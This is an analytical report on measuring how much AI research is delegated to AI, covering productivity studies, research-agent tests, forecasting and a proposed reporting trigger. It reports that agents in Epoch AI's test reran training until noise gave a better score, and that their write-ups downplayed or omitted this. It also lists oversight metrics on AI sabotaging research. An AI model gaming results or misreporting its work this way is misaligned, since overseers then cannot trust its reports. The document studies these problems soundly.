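The best evidence on the effects of different kinds of AI use comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates how the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers changed after they adopted AI tools. It distinguishes between autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that complete an assigned task without oversight.

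The study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Non-adopters from the same period would have been a less reliable comparison because some may have been using AI privately. The table gives the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the developer's output before adoption. For agents working alone, it counts only the work those agents produced.

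| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the headline increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The sums combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. The figure for releases leaves out agents working alone, because they can't publish a release.

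Agents that worked alongside developers raised releases by about 10 percentage points more than autocomplete did. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 9.5 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The increase in releases also varied by product, from 29% for Claude Code to about 1% for GitHub's agent and 0.2% for OpenAI's Codex. The last two figures are not reliably different from zero. Demirer and colleagues can't separate the effect of each tool from differences between the developers who chose it.

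Less of the gain in coding reached users with agents than with autocomplete. For every 10-point rise in commits, releases rose by 2.8 points with autocomplete and 1.9 points with agents working alongside the developer. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to later human stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra AI code is a poor replacement for people at those stages. They also found more new apps in several app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps.

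These results provide a rough test of weighting. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 knew only the results for autocomplete and assumed that releases grow in proportion to lines of code. She would have predicted that agents working alongside the developer would raise releases by 33%, when the actual increase was 20%. Weighting the lines by autonomy, with 0.1 for suggestions and 0.9 for agents, would have raised her prediction to about 300%. Even a weight of 0.4 for agents would have raised it to 133%.

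Weighting makes this forecast much worse because the weights describe who made the decisions, which has little to do with how much software gets finished. A weighted measure is therefore a poor stand-in for productivity, but that isn't a reason to reject it as a measure of automation. A developer whose agent writes most of her code has delegated a great deal even if she publishes only slightly more often.

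### Judgment and willingness

Weighted measures have a much shorter history than raw volume. Anthropic has data on lines of code per engineer going back to 2021, but has published only two values of its index. The ratings also depend on judgment, whereas two people who count the same tokens will get the same number.

Raw volume doesn't measure delegation, but it can still predict an outcome better than the delegated share does if raters estimate that share with enough error. Suppose a laboratory's true delegated share has a correlation of 0.8 with some later outcome and varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the raters' errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, half the variance in the measured share is noise, and the correlation falls to 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. Raw volume would then be the better predictor if its correlation with the outcome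 were 0.6.

The measured share can also rise because people become more willing to delegate. If the head of a laboratory told staff to hand whole tasks to agents, the share could double in a month even if the models stayed the same. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests, and a target for delegation would be just as easy to set.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) models tools that assist a developer separately from agents that a developer can delegate to, and compares how long each way of working takes. In 2023, agents such as AutoGPT could write files and correct their own errors. But the best model at the time solved only 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, so delegating nearly always took longer than not delegating.

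This comparison implies that a small gain in ability can cause a large jump in delegation. Suppose a researcher needs two hours to do a task with an assistant. If she delegates it, she spends one hour writing the request and checking the result, plus another two hours doing the task if the agent fails. With a success rate of 45%, delegation takes 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.1 hours on average, so she keeps doing such tasks with the assistant. With a success rate of 55%, it takes 1.9 hours, so she delegates all of them. A gain of 10 percentage points in the agent's success rate therefore raises the share she delegates from 0% to 100%.

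Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. On a further 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is much more gradual than the led share's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, although the periods overlap only partly and the two figures measure different things.

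This weakens the led share as an estimate of how capable the models are, but not as a measure of research automation, because AI does the work in place of people whatever their reasons for delegating.

### Two tests of unaided research

Tests in which agents attempt a whole research project give independent evidence of what AI can do alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would have graded any submission.

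Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional compute credit and full web access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents' early ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. The agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit for model use unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

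Kirgis and colleagues note that their reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had reasons not to use blind review. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The test also covers only two papers, though a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, reproduced nearly all of the same failures.

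On Epoch AI's scale, these projects would be level 5, or level 4 if the final grading counts as supervision, because the rating doesn't depend on whether the work succeeded. Suppose a laboratory had given an agent such a project in month B and estimated that a person would need 400 hours to do it. The delegated share would rise from 25% to 46%, or 650 of 1,400 hours, but the project would have produced no publishable research. If the laboratory rated each phase separately, it would see that the agent had built and run experiments well but had chosen them badly. Token counts would also rise, but they wouldn't show which phase was weak.

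Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can find a new training method as good as one that people found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked to improve on a strong existing post-training method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the recent paper the technique came from.

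On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and with similar training time it achieved only 15%. The small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still fell short of its result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult for them, at least in this case. So far, the evaluation has compared models against only one paper.

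Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A rating model that relied on such write-ups could easily count a failed project as a success.

The results of the two tests are broadly consistent with Anthropic's index. On the index, AI led a substantial part of the research, but none of it was at level 5. In the tests, agents could do much of the work inside a project but couldn't produce good research from a question alone. If Anthropic had reported that a quarter of its research was at level 5, these results would have been a strong reason to doubt it. A code share of 80% would have been equally compatible with these results or the opposite ones.

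Tests of shorter tasks are harder to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval of the published text. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. Discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust, though it concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The estimates are too uncertain to show that an index agrees closely with them.

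Ramez Naam estimated from OpenAI's published success rates that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. If Anthropic's agents were similar, Claude could lead 26% of the company's research only if people often stepped in or accepted frequent failures, both of which Level 4 allows.

### How much faster research becomes

Kirgis and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues (2026) among others, point out that forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume AI will soon do AI research. A rising led share seems to support such forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much research speeds up as a result.

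Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, but gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. These should produce somewhat different multiples because output per engineer began to climb in 2025. Open-source developers who adopted agents had a similar increase in lines of code, 741% or a factor of 8.4, while their releases rose by 20%. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counts merged code, its engineers work full time, and the open-source estimate gives equal weight to people who rarely wrote code before. Still, code can increase eightfold while finished work increases only a little.

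The median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 poll estimated producing about four times as much output with AI. If that held for all of a researcher's work, AI would have cut the time it took by 75%. But Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February. Unless that share jumped within a few weeks, nearly all of the gain, whatever its true size, must have come from assisted work.

Amdahl's law gives the limit for August. If led work accounted for 26% of research time and became instantaneous, research would be at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast from that change alone. This calculation makes several assumptions:

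- The 26% is a share of the time the same research would take people without AI.
- Led work takes no time at all, including supervision, review and waiting for training runs.
- Everything else takes as long as before, and people move on to it immediately.
- None of the led work is extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The table shows how the result changes if AI-led work still takes some time or if AI-assisted work gets faster too. The shares of research (26% at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% at lower levels) are in line with Anthropic's August figures, but the speeds are invented.

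| What changes | Time left | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Led work becomes instantaneous | 74% | 1.35 times |
| Led work takes a fifth as long | 79% | 1.26 times |
| Level 3 work takes half as long | 68% | 1.47 times |
| Led work becomes instantaneous and level 3 work takes half as long | 42% | 2.38 times |

Doing level 3 work twice as fast would speed up research more than making all AI-led work instantaneous. The AI-led share is therefore a poor guide to acceleration as long as most research is at level 3. To estimate acceleration, a laboratory would need to know how much time AI saves at every level.

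Economists have a similar limit. Demirer and colleagues cite a result by Jones that fully automating tasks with a share s of spending raises output by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s), which assumes an elasticity of 0.5. For an elasticity σ below 1, and if people put the same effort into the remaining tasks as before, the standard version of this model gives:

maximum factor = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

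If s is 26%, the maximum is 1.35 when σ is 0.5 but only about 1.11 when σ is 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Nobody knows whether that value applies to AI research. If it does, automating a quarter of the work would make little difference until people could do the rest faster.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That is compatible with METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, because more computing power could account for much of the gain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the speed of research rose with the square root of spending on computing, a fourfold increase in spending would double that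 speed without any help from AI.

### What the capability index can add

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its trend could measure acceleration because it doesn't depend on how a laboratory describes its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174, up from the 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. The new score is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted.

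Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that same month, but the change moved recent models' scores by only about one point on average, so it probably doesn't explain the record. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but call the score "just one data point".

The index also accelerated earlier, in late 2024, when laboratories introduced models that reason at length before they answer. More than a year later, in February 2026, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. The index can therefore rise faster with very little delegation, and someone who saw the November score without knowing its cause couldn't tell whether it came from a new training method, more computing power or Claude's own research.

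Benchmark scores may also rise faster than usefulness. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the index.

The index would be more informative if researchers compared each company with itself over time. They could check whether a company's models improved faster after its led share rose, and whether larger rises were followed by larger improvements. They would have to allow for a delay, since a model released in November may depend mostly on research from the spring. This comparison isn't possible yet because there are only two published values of the led share, both for one company.

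### A study that could decide the matter

Several laboratories could settle much of this by giving monthly data to an outside group for two years. Each would report its raw volume, in tokens and hours of AI work, and its hours of research at each autonomy level. The outside group would fix the weights and rating rules before seeing any data, and check a random sample of the ratings against session logs every month.

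The study would need outcomes that don't depend on the ratings. For research automation, it could measure the hours of human work, including supervision and review, that a fixed set of tasks takes. The tasks might be adding an evaluation, reproducing a published result and finding out why a training run failed. For research acceleration, it could measure the computing power a laboratory needs to train a model to a fixed score, since better methods reduce that amount even when the budget doesn't change.

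The researchers would then compare forecasts of each outcome three months ahead. If y is the outcome and x is the measure they are testing, the forecast is:

predicted y in three months = a + b × y now + c × x now

They would estimate a, b and c from earlier months only. One version would leave out x, another would use the logarithm of raw volume as x, and a third would use the delegated share. Including the current value of y keeps a rising series from getting credit just for following a rising trend. With the first twelve months as a starting sample, two years of data allow ten forecasts per laboratory.

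The table gives invented results for human hours per job, as the average size of the forecast errors.

| Laboratory | No usage metric | With raw volume | With delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| B | 3.0 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| C | 1.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| D | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Average | 2.25 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.75 hours |

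If the delegated share reduced the average error by 12.5% compared with raw volume and did better in three of four laboratories, the result would be encouraging but not decisive. Even if the two measures were equally good, the delegated share would do better in at least three of four laboratories 31% of the time. Few companies do this kind of research, so the study would also have to compare teams within each laboratory. Forty teams would provide much more information than four companies, but less than forty independent laboratories, because teams at the same company use the same models.

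Comparing teams could also show whether the delegated share rises because people are more willing to delegate or because the models are more capable. The laboratory could choose half its teams at random and encourage them to delegate more for three months, without giving them better models. If their delegated share rose but their jobs took just as many human hours, the increase would reflect willingness alone. The laboratory could then give some teams a new model a month before the others. If those teams needed fewer hours and their delegated share rose too, the increase would reflect what the models can do.

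Before the study begins, the researchers should publish how much better than raw volume the delegated share must perform to be worth measuring. They might require an average error at least 10% lower, and a lower error for most teams at every laboratory. They should apply the rule separately to automation and acceleration, because the delegated share could well meet the threshold for automation but not for acceleration. A laboratory should then use it to decide how much supervision its agents need, but use something else to forecast how fast its models will improve.

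## Reporting the measure and using it as a warning trigger

A government can't rely on a company's delegated share unless someone outside the company can check how the company calculated it. Checking it requires a standard report that includes more than the headline figure.

### A report that an outsider could check

The report should start with the hours of research done at each autonomy level in each phase. The table below is an invented monthly report from a laboratory that does 10,000 hours of research, measured in human-time equivalent.

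| Phase | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 400 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 800 | 2.5% |
| Design | 200 | 200 | 400 | 480 | 120 | 0 | 1,400 | 9% |
| Build | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,700 | 1,280 | 20 | 3,600 | 36% |
| Run | 50 | 50 | 200 | 700 | 720 | 80 | 1,800 | 44% |
| Analyze | 150 | 150 | 480 | 600 | 220 | 0 | 1,600 | 14% |
| Communicate | 200 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 | 800 | 5% |
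| All research | 1,100 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 | 100 | 10,000 | 25% |

Readers need the delegated share for each phase because an important change in one phase may barely affect the headline share. If the delegated share of the decide phase rose from 2.5% to 50%, AI would be leading half the work of choosing what to study, but the headline share would rise by less than four percentage points.

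The rest of the report should give outsiders enough information to test these numbers.

| What the laboratory reports | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The unit, the denominator, the number of tasks and the hours of extra work | Time people on a few of the tasks, and ask staff what they did on randomly chosen half-days |
| Raw volume, such as tokens, agent hours and all hours of AI work (8,900 in the example) | Compare it with computing bills |
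| Review depth for each class of consequence | Compare a sample of reported reviews with how long each reviewer viewed the change |
| The rating model, its instructions, its error rates and the share of borderline or unknown work | Rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings |
| Which tools the logs cover, which they miss, and how the laboratory counts subagents | Trace a sample of internal computing jobs to rated tasks |
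| Every change of method, with new ratings of old samples | Apply the new method to the same samples |

For the last row, the laboratory has to store a few hundred rated tasks from each month, along with their logs. Without them, nobody could later tell a change in delegation from a change in method.

Outside checks can also catch simple mistakes, like the miscounted survey response that METR (2026) found at Anthropic. In its updated review, METR had no remaining objection to how the company presented its evidence.

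### Who has proposed what

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, several of them from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, proposed 14 metrics. Some track the extent of automation, and others track oversight or AI progress, including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. Their paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people more time and better tools for checking.

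| Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of AI research tasks | Extent, progress | High | Tests are tidier than real research |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Extent, progress, oversight | Moderate | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Oversight | Low to moderate | They don't show whether AI would do so unprompted |
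| 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | Oversight | High | Models may notice that they are in a test |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Extent, progress | Moderate to high | The cause may not be AI research |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, oversight | High | Answers are subjective |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
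| 8. How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight | Moderate | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Oversight | Low to moderate | Companies may define defects differently |
| 10. Incidents in which AI subverts research | Oversight | Low to moderate | AI may hide them |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding |
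| 12. How the company divides its computing | Extent | Moderate to high | Customer demand affects it |
| 13. Capital share of research spending | Extent | High | Larger training runs raise it |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Extent, oversight | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

None of these metrics measures the share of work done at each level of autonomy, so the delegated share would add new information. The other metrics would also help readers interpret it. For example, a rise in delegation is more worrying if defects in AI's work become more common at the same time.

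Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, with the results perhaps published only as industry totals. They suggest that nonprofits and other third parties use public sources to estimate headcount and the division of computing, and build the surveys and time-tracking tools that companies need.

The paper acknowledges that this approach has limits. Many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened, when there may be little time left to respond. Companies may define tasks differently, and they would collect most of the data themselves, so they could understate automation to avoid government intervention. Progress may also be far from proportional to automation. If people still had to set the direction of research, AI could do nearly everything else without speeding up progress much. Automating that last task could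 then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

The Georgetown workshop report by Toner and colleagues comes closer to proposing a delegation measure. It lists the size and sophistication of the tasks companies delegate to AI among the most valuable indicators, but not among the easiest to collect. Possible measures include how often people review or intervene, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. The report also recommends tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released, because a delegated share doesn't measure that gap.

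A year earlier, METR had asked the US government to measure the automation of research. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission on the government's AI Action Plan, recommended tracking how much leading AI developers and other critical industries rely on AI. It gave the ratio of research spending on computing to research spending on labor as an example of a figure to request. It also suggested adding questions to existing federal surveys of businesses.

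OpenAI wants some disclosure to be compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, proposes that developers publish reports on how they track progress toward recursive self-improvement, with sensitive details removed. Developers would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements periodically. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) repeated OpenAI's call for shared measures and said that safety requirements should apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable models.

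In a commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations and omits steps that some of them, including comparable transparency reports, depend on. This is a serious problem for a delegation measure because OpenAI publishes success rates and Anthropic publishes a share of work. A law that only told both to report their progress would produce figures nobody could compare. Someone has to set the unit, the denominator and the rating rules first.

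Anthropic has asked other developers to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. It also plans to embed outside evaluators, which would be the strongest check proposed so far. But the plan is voluntary, so it may not work when a company would rather not report, which is when a warning trigger is most useful.

### What the law requires

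California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI don't appear to require any company to report how much of its research it delegates to AI. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal indicators of this kind. SB 53 does cover companies' internal use of their own models. Chan and colleagues note that large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But this description need not include a measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU code, among other laws, describes how the company assesses and reduces risks.

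The evidence about New York's RAISE Act is less direct. OpenAI supported the act, but in September it said that companies should have to track their progress publicly and promised to continue "even without such a requirement". It is unlikely to have written this if the act already contained one.

### A trigger at 20%

Suppose a law required a laboratory to notify the government when its delegated share exceeded 20% of human-time equivalent for two consecutive months. Suppose also that each monthly estimate has a 95% margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, as in the check of 400 items for Anthropic's index. (Weighting by hours would usually make the margin wider.) If errors are independent from month to month, the chances are as follows.

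| True share in both months | Chance that one month's estimate is above 20% | Chance that both are |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 19% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 21% | 80% | 64% |
| 22% | 95% | 91% |

Requiring two months prevents many false alarms, but not all. If the true share stayed at 19% for a year, the laboratory would have about a 33% chance of sending at least one false notice, compared with 93% under a single-month rule. A notice should therefore lead to an outside check of the ratings before anyone considers limits on research.

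Waiting for a second month doesn't help if the rating model makes the same mistakes every month. Under the invented error rates for Anthropic's index, the uncorrected share reaches 20% when the true share is only 12.5%. Correcting for these errors works only while the error rates are up to date. Suppose a new rating model wrongly labels 7% of other work as delegated, down from 10%, but the laboratory keeps using the old rate. If the true share were 22%, the corrected share would be about 19% every month, and the laboratory might never notify anyone.

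The next table covers nine months at the invented laboratory, ending with the month in the sample report. The laboratory does 10,000 hours of research every month.

| Month | Hours of AI work (raw volume) | True delegated share | Estimated delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 8,200 | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 8,600 | 11% | 12% |
| 4 | 8,700 | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 8,700 | 17% | 18% |
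| 6 | 8,800 | 19% | 20.6% |
| 7 | 8,800 | 21% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 8,900 | 22% | 21.5% |
| 9 | 8,900 | 24% | 25% |

With perfect measurement, the laboratory would notify the government after month 8. In practice it does so after month 9, because the estimate for month 7 is too low. The estimate for month 6 is too high, but the two-month rule prevents a false alarm.

A raw-volume trigger at 8,000 hours would lead to a notice after month 3, when staff have just started using chatbots for small parts of their work and the true delegated share is 11%. From then until month 9, raw volume grows by 3% while the delegated share more than doubles. A threshold of 8,850 hours would produce a notice after month 9, but nobody would have had a reason to choose that number in advance.

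Even an accurate trigger can be slow. If Anthropic's led share rose by the same amount each month between February and August, it passed 20% in July, and a two-month rule would have produced a notice at the end of August, when the share was 26%. A law could add a faster rule for sudden jumps, requiring notice after one month if the estimate is more than 2.4 points above the threshold. At a true share of 19%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in 400. A separate, lower threshold for the decide phase would help with the problem Chan and colleagues describe, in which automating the last human task barely changes the total.

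### Lowering the figure without changing the work

A trigger gives companies a reason to underreport delegation. (They can also have a reason to exaggerate it, since Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investors.) The invented laboratory, with 2,500 delegated hours in month 9, could get below 20% in several ways.

A laboratory could lower its reported share of delegated work by having its agents ask for permission at every step. A researcher might click "yes" forty times in two minutes, and the laboratory would count each click as a human decision. If this moves 600 hours from level 4 to level 3, the share falls from 25% to 19%. Under the tie-breaking rules, such decisions already count as the AI's, and an auditor can look for approvals that took only a second or two, although an expert who understood the question immediately could also approve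 it that quickly. The laboratory would have to keep detailed records of what its staff do, which they may resent.

Splitting a long task into several requests can lower its level. Suppose an agent writes a ten-step plan, and the researcher pastes the steps back one at a time in separate sessions. Each request looks like close direction by the researcher, although the AI planned everything. To detect this, an auditor would have to join the sessions that pursued the same outcome and find out where the plan came from. This takes much longer than rating sessions one by one, and the auditor will sometimes join work that was separate. If the researcher worked out each step herself after seeing the previous result, the lower level is correct.

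Relabelling tasks is an even easier way to lower the reported share. If the laboratory classifies 700 delegated hours of monitoring training runs as "operations" instead of research, those hours drop out of both the delegated hours and the total, and the share falls to 1,800 of 9,300 hours, or 19%. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the list of research tasks for a year and requiring figures under both the old and new lists when the list changes, but new kinds of research may not fit the list until the next revision.

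The laboratory could also move 700 delegated hours to a tool whose logs it doesn't collect. If this work then appears in the records as unaided human work, the share falls to 18%. Such gaps can appear without intent to deceive; OpenAI attributes those in its own usage figures to how quickly its tools change.

A warning trigger that covered only some tools could cause work to shift to others. OpenAI saw a similar shift after it required its researchers in August to run GPT-6 Astra in more secure environments. According to OpenAI's published figures, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Nobody was trying to avoid measurement in this case.

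An auditor can find work done in unmeasured tools by comparing the total computing the company uses to run models internally with the computing its rated tasks account for. The company should publish the difference. The auditor would need access to some of the company's most sensitive records to make this comparison, and to expense records to find models that staff rent from other companies.

Employees may notice manipulation that auditors miss. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, so an employee who exposed a misleading but lawful figure might not be protected. They suggest protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies, like those in SB 53.

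### Burden and confidentiality

Companies could object to the workload, which would be heavy for a startup but not for the few companies that OpenAI wants to regulate. Rating 400 tasks twice takes about 270 hours, so a monthly check would occupy nearly two full-time people. Linking logs from every tool would take more work, especially at first. Much of the other data already exists. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track their computing closely anyway, and they describe separating its cost from labor costs as straightforward accounting.

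Toner and colleagues raise a better objection to a legal requirement. Some workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies were willing to share information informally. A strict law could give company lawyers more control over what the government sees, and it could lock in a measure that soon becomes outdated. A law could avoid locking in the measure by requiring a report and letting CAISI update the method. The lawyers' control is harder to avoid, but a warning trigger can't rely on informal sharing, because a company close to the threshold could stop sharing.

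Some parts of the report need more confidentiality than others. Chan and colleagues rate information about how computing is divided and about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. A breakdown by phase could also show competitors where agents help most. The headline share is probably much less sensitive, since Anthropic chose to publish its own.

Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed information and the public a more general report. The public report could include the headline share, its margin of error and whether the company had sent a notice, and the government could receive the full table. METR (2025) also recommends collecting data in ways that protect privacy.

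Publishing only an industry average would protect companies further, but the average would be useless as a trigger. If one company delegates 36% of its research and three others of the same size delegate 8% each, the average is 15%, which hides the first company's much higher figure. The government needs each company's figure, even if the public sees only the average.
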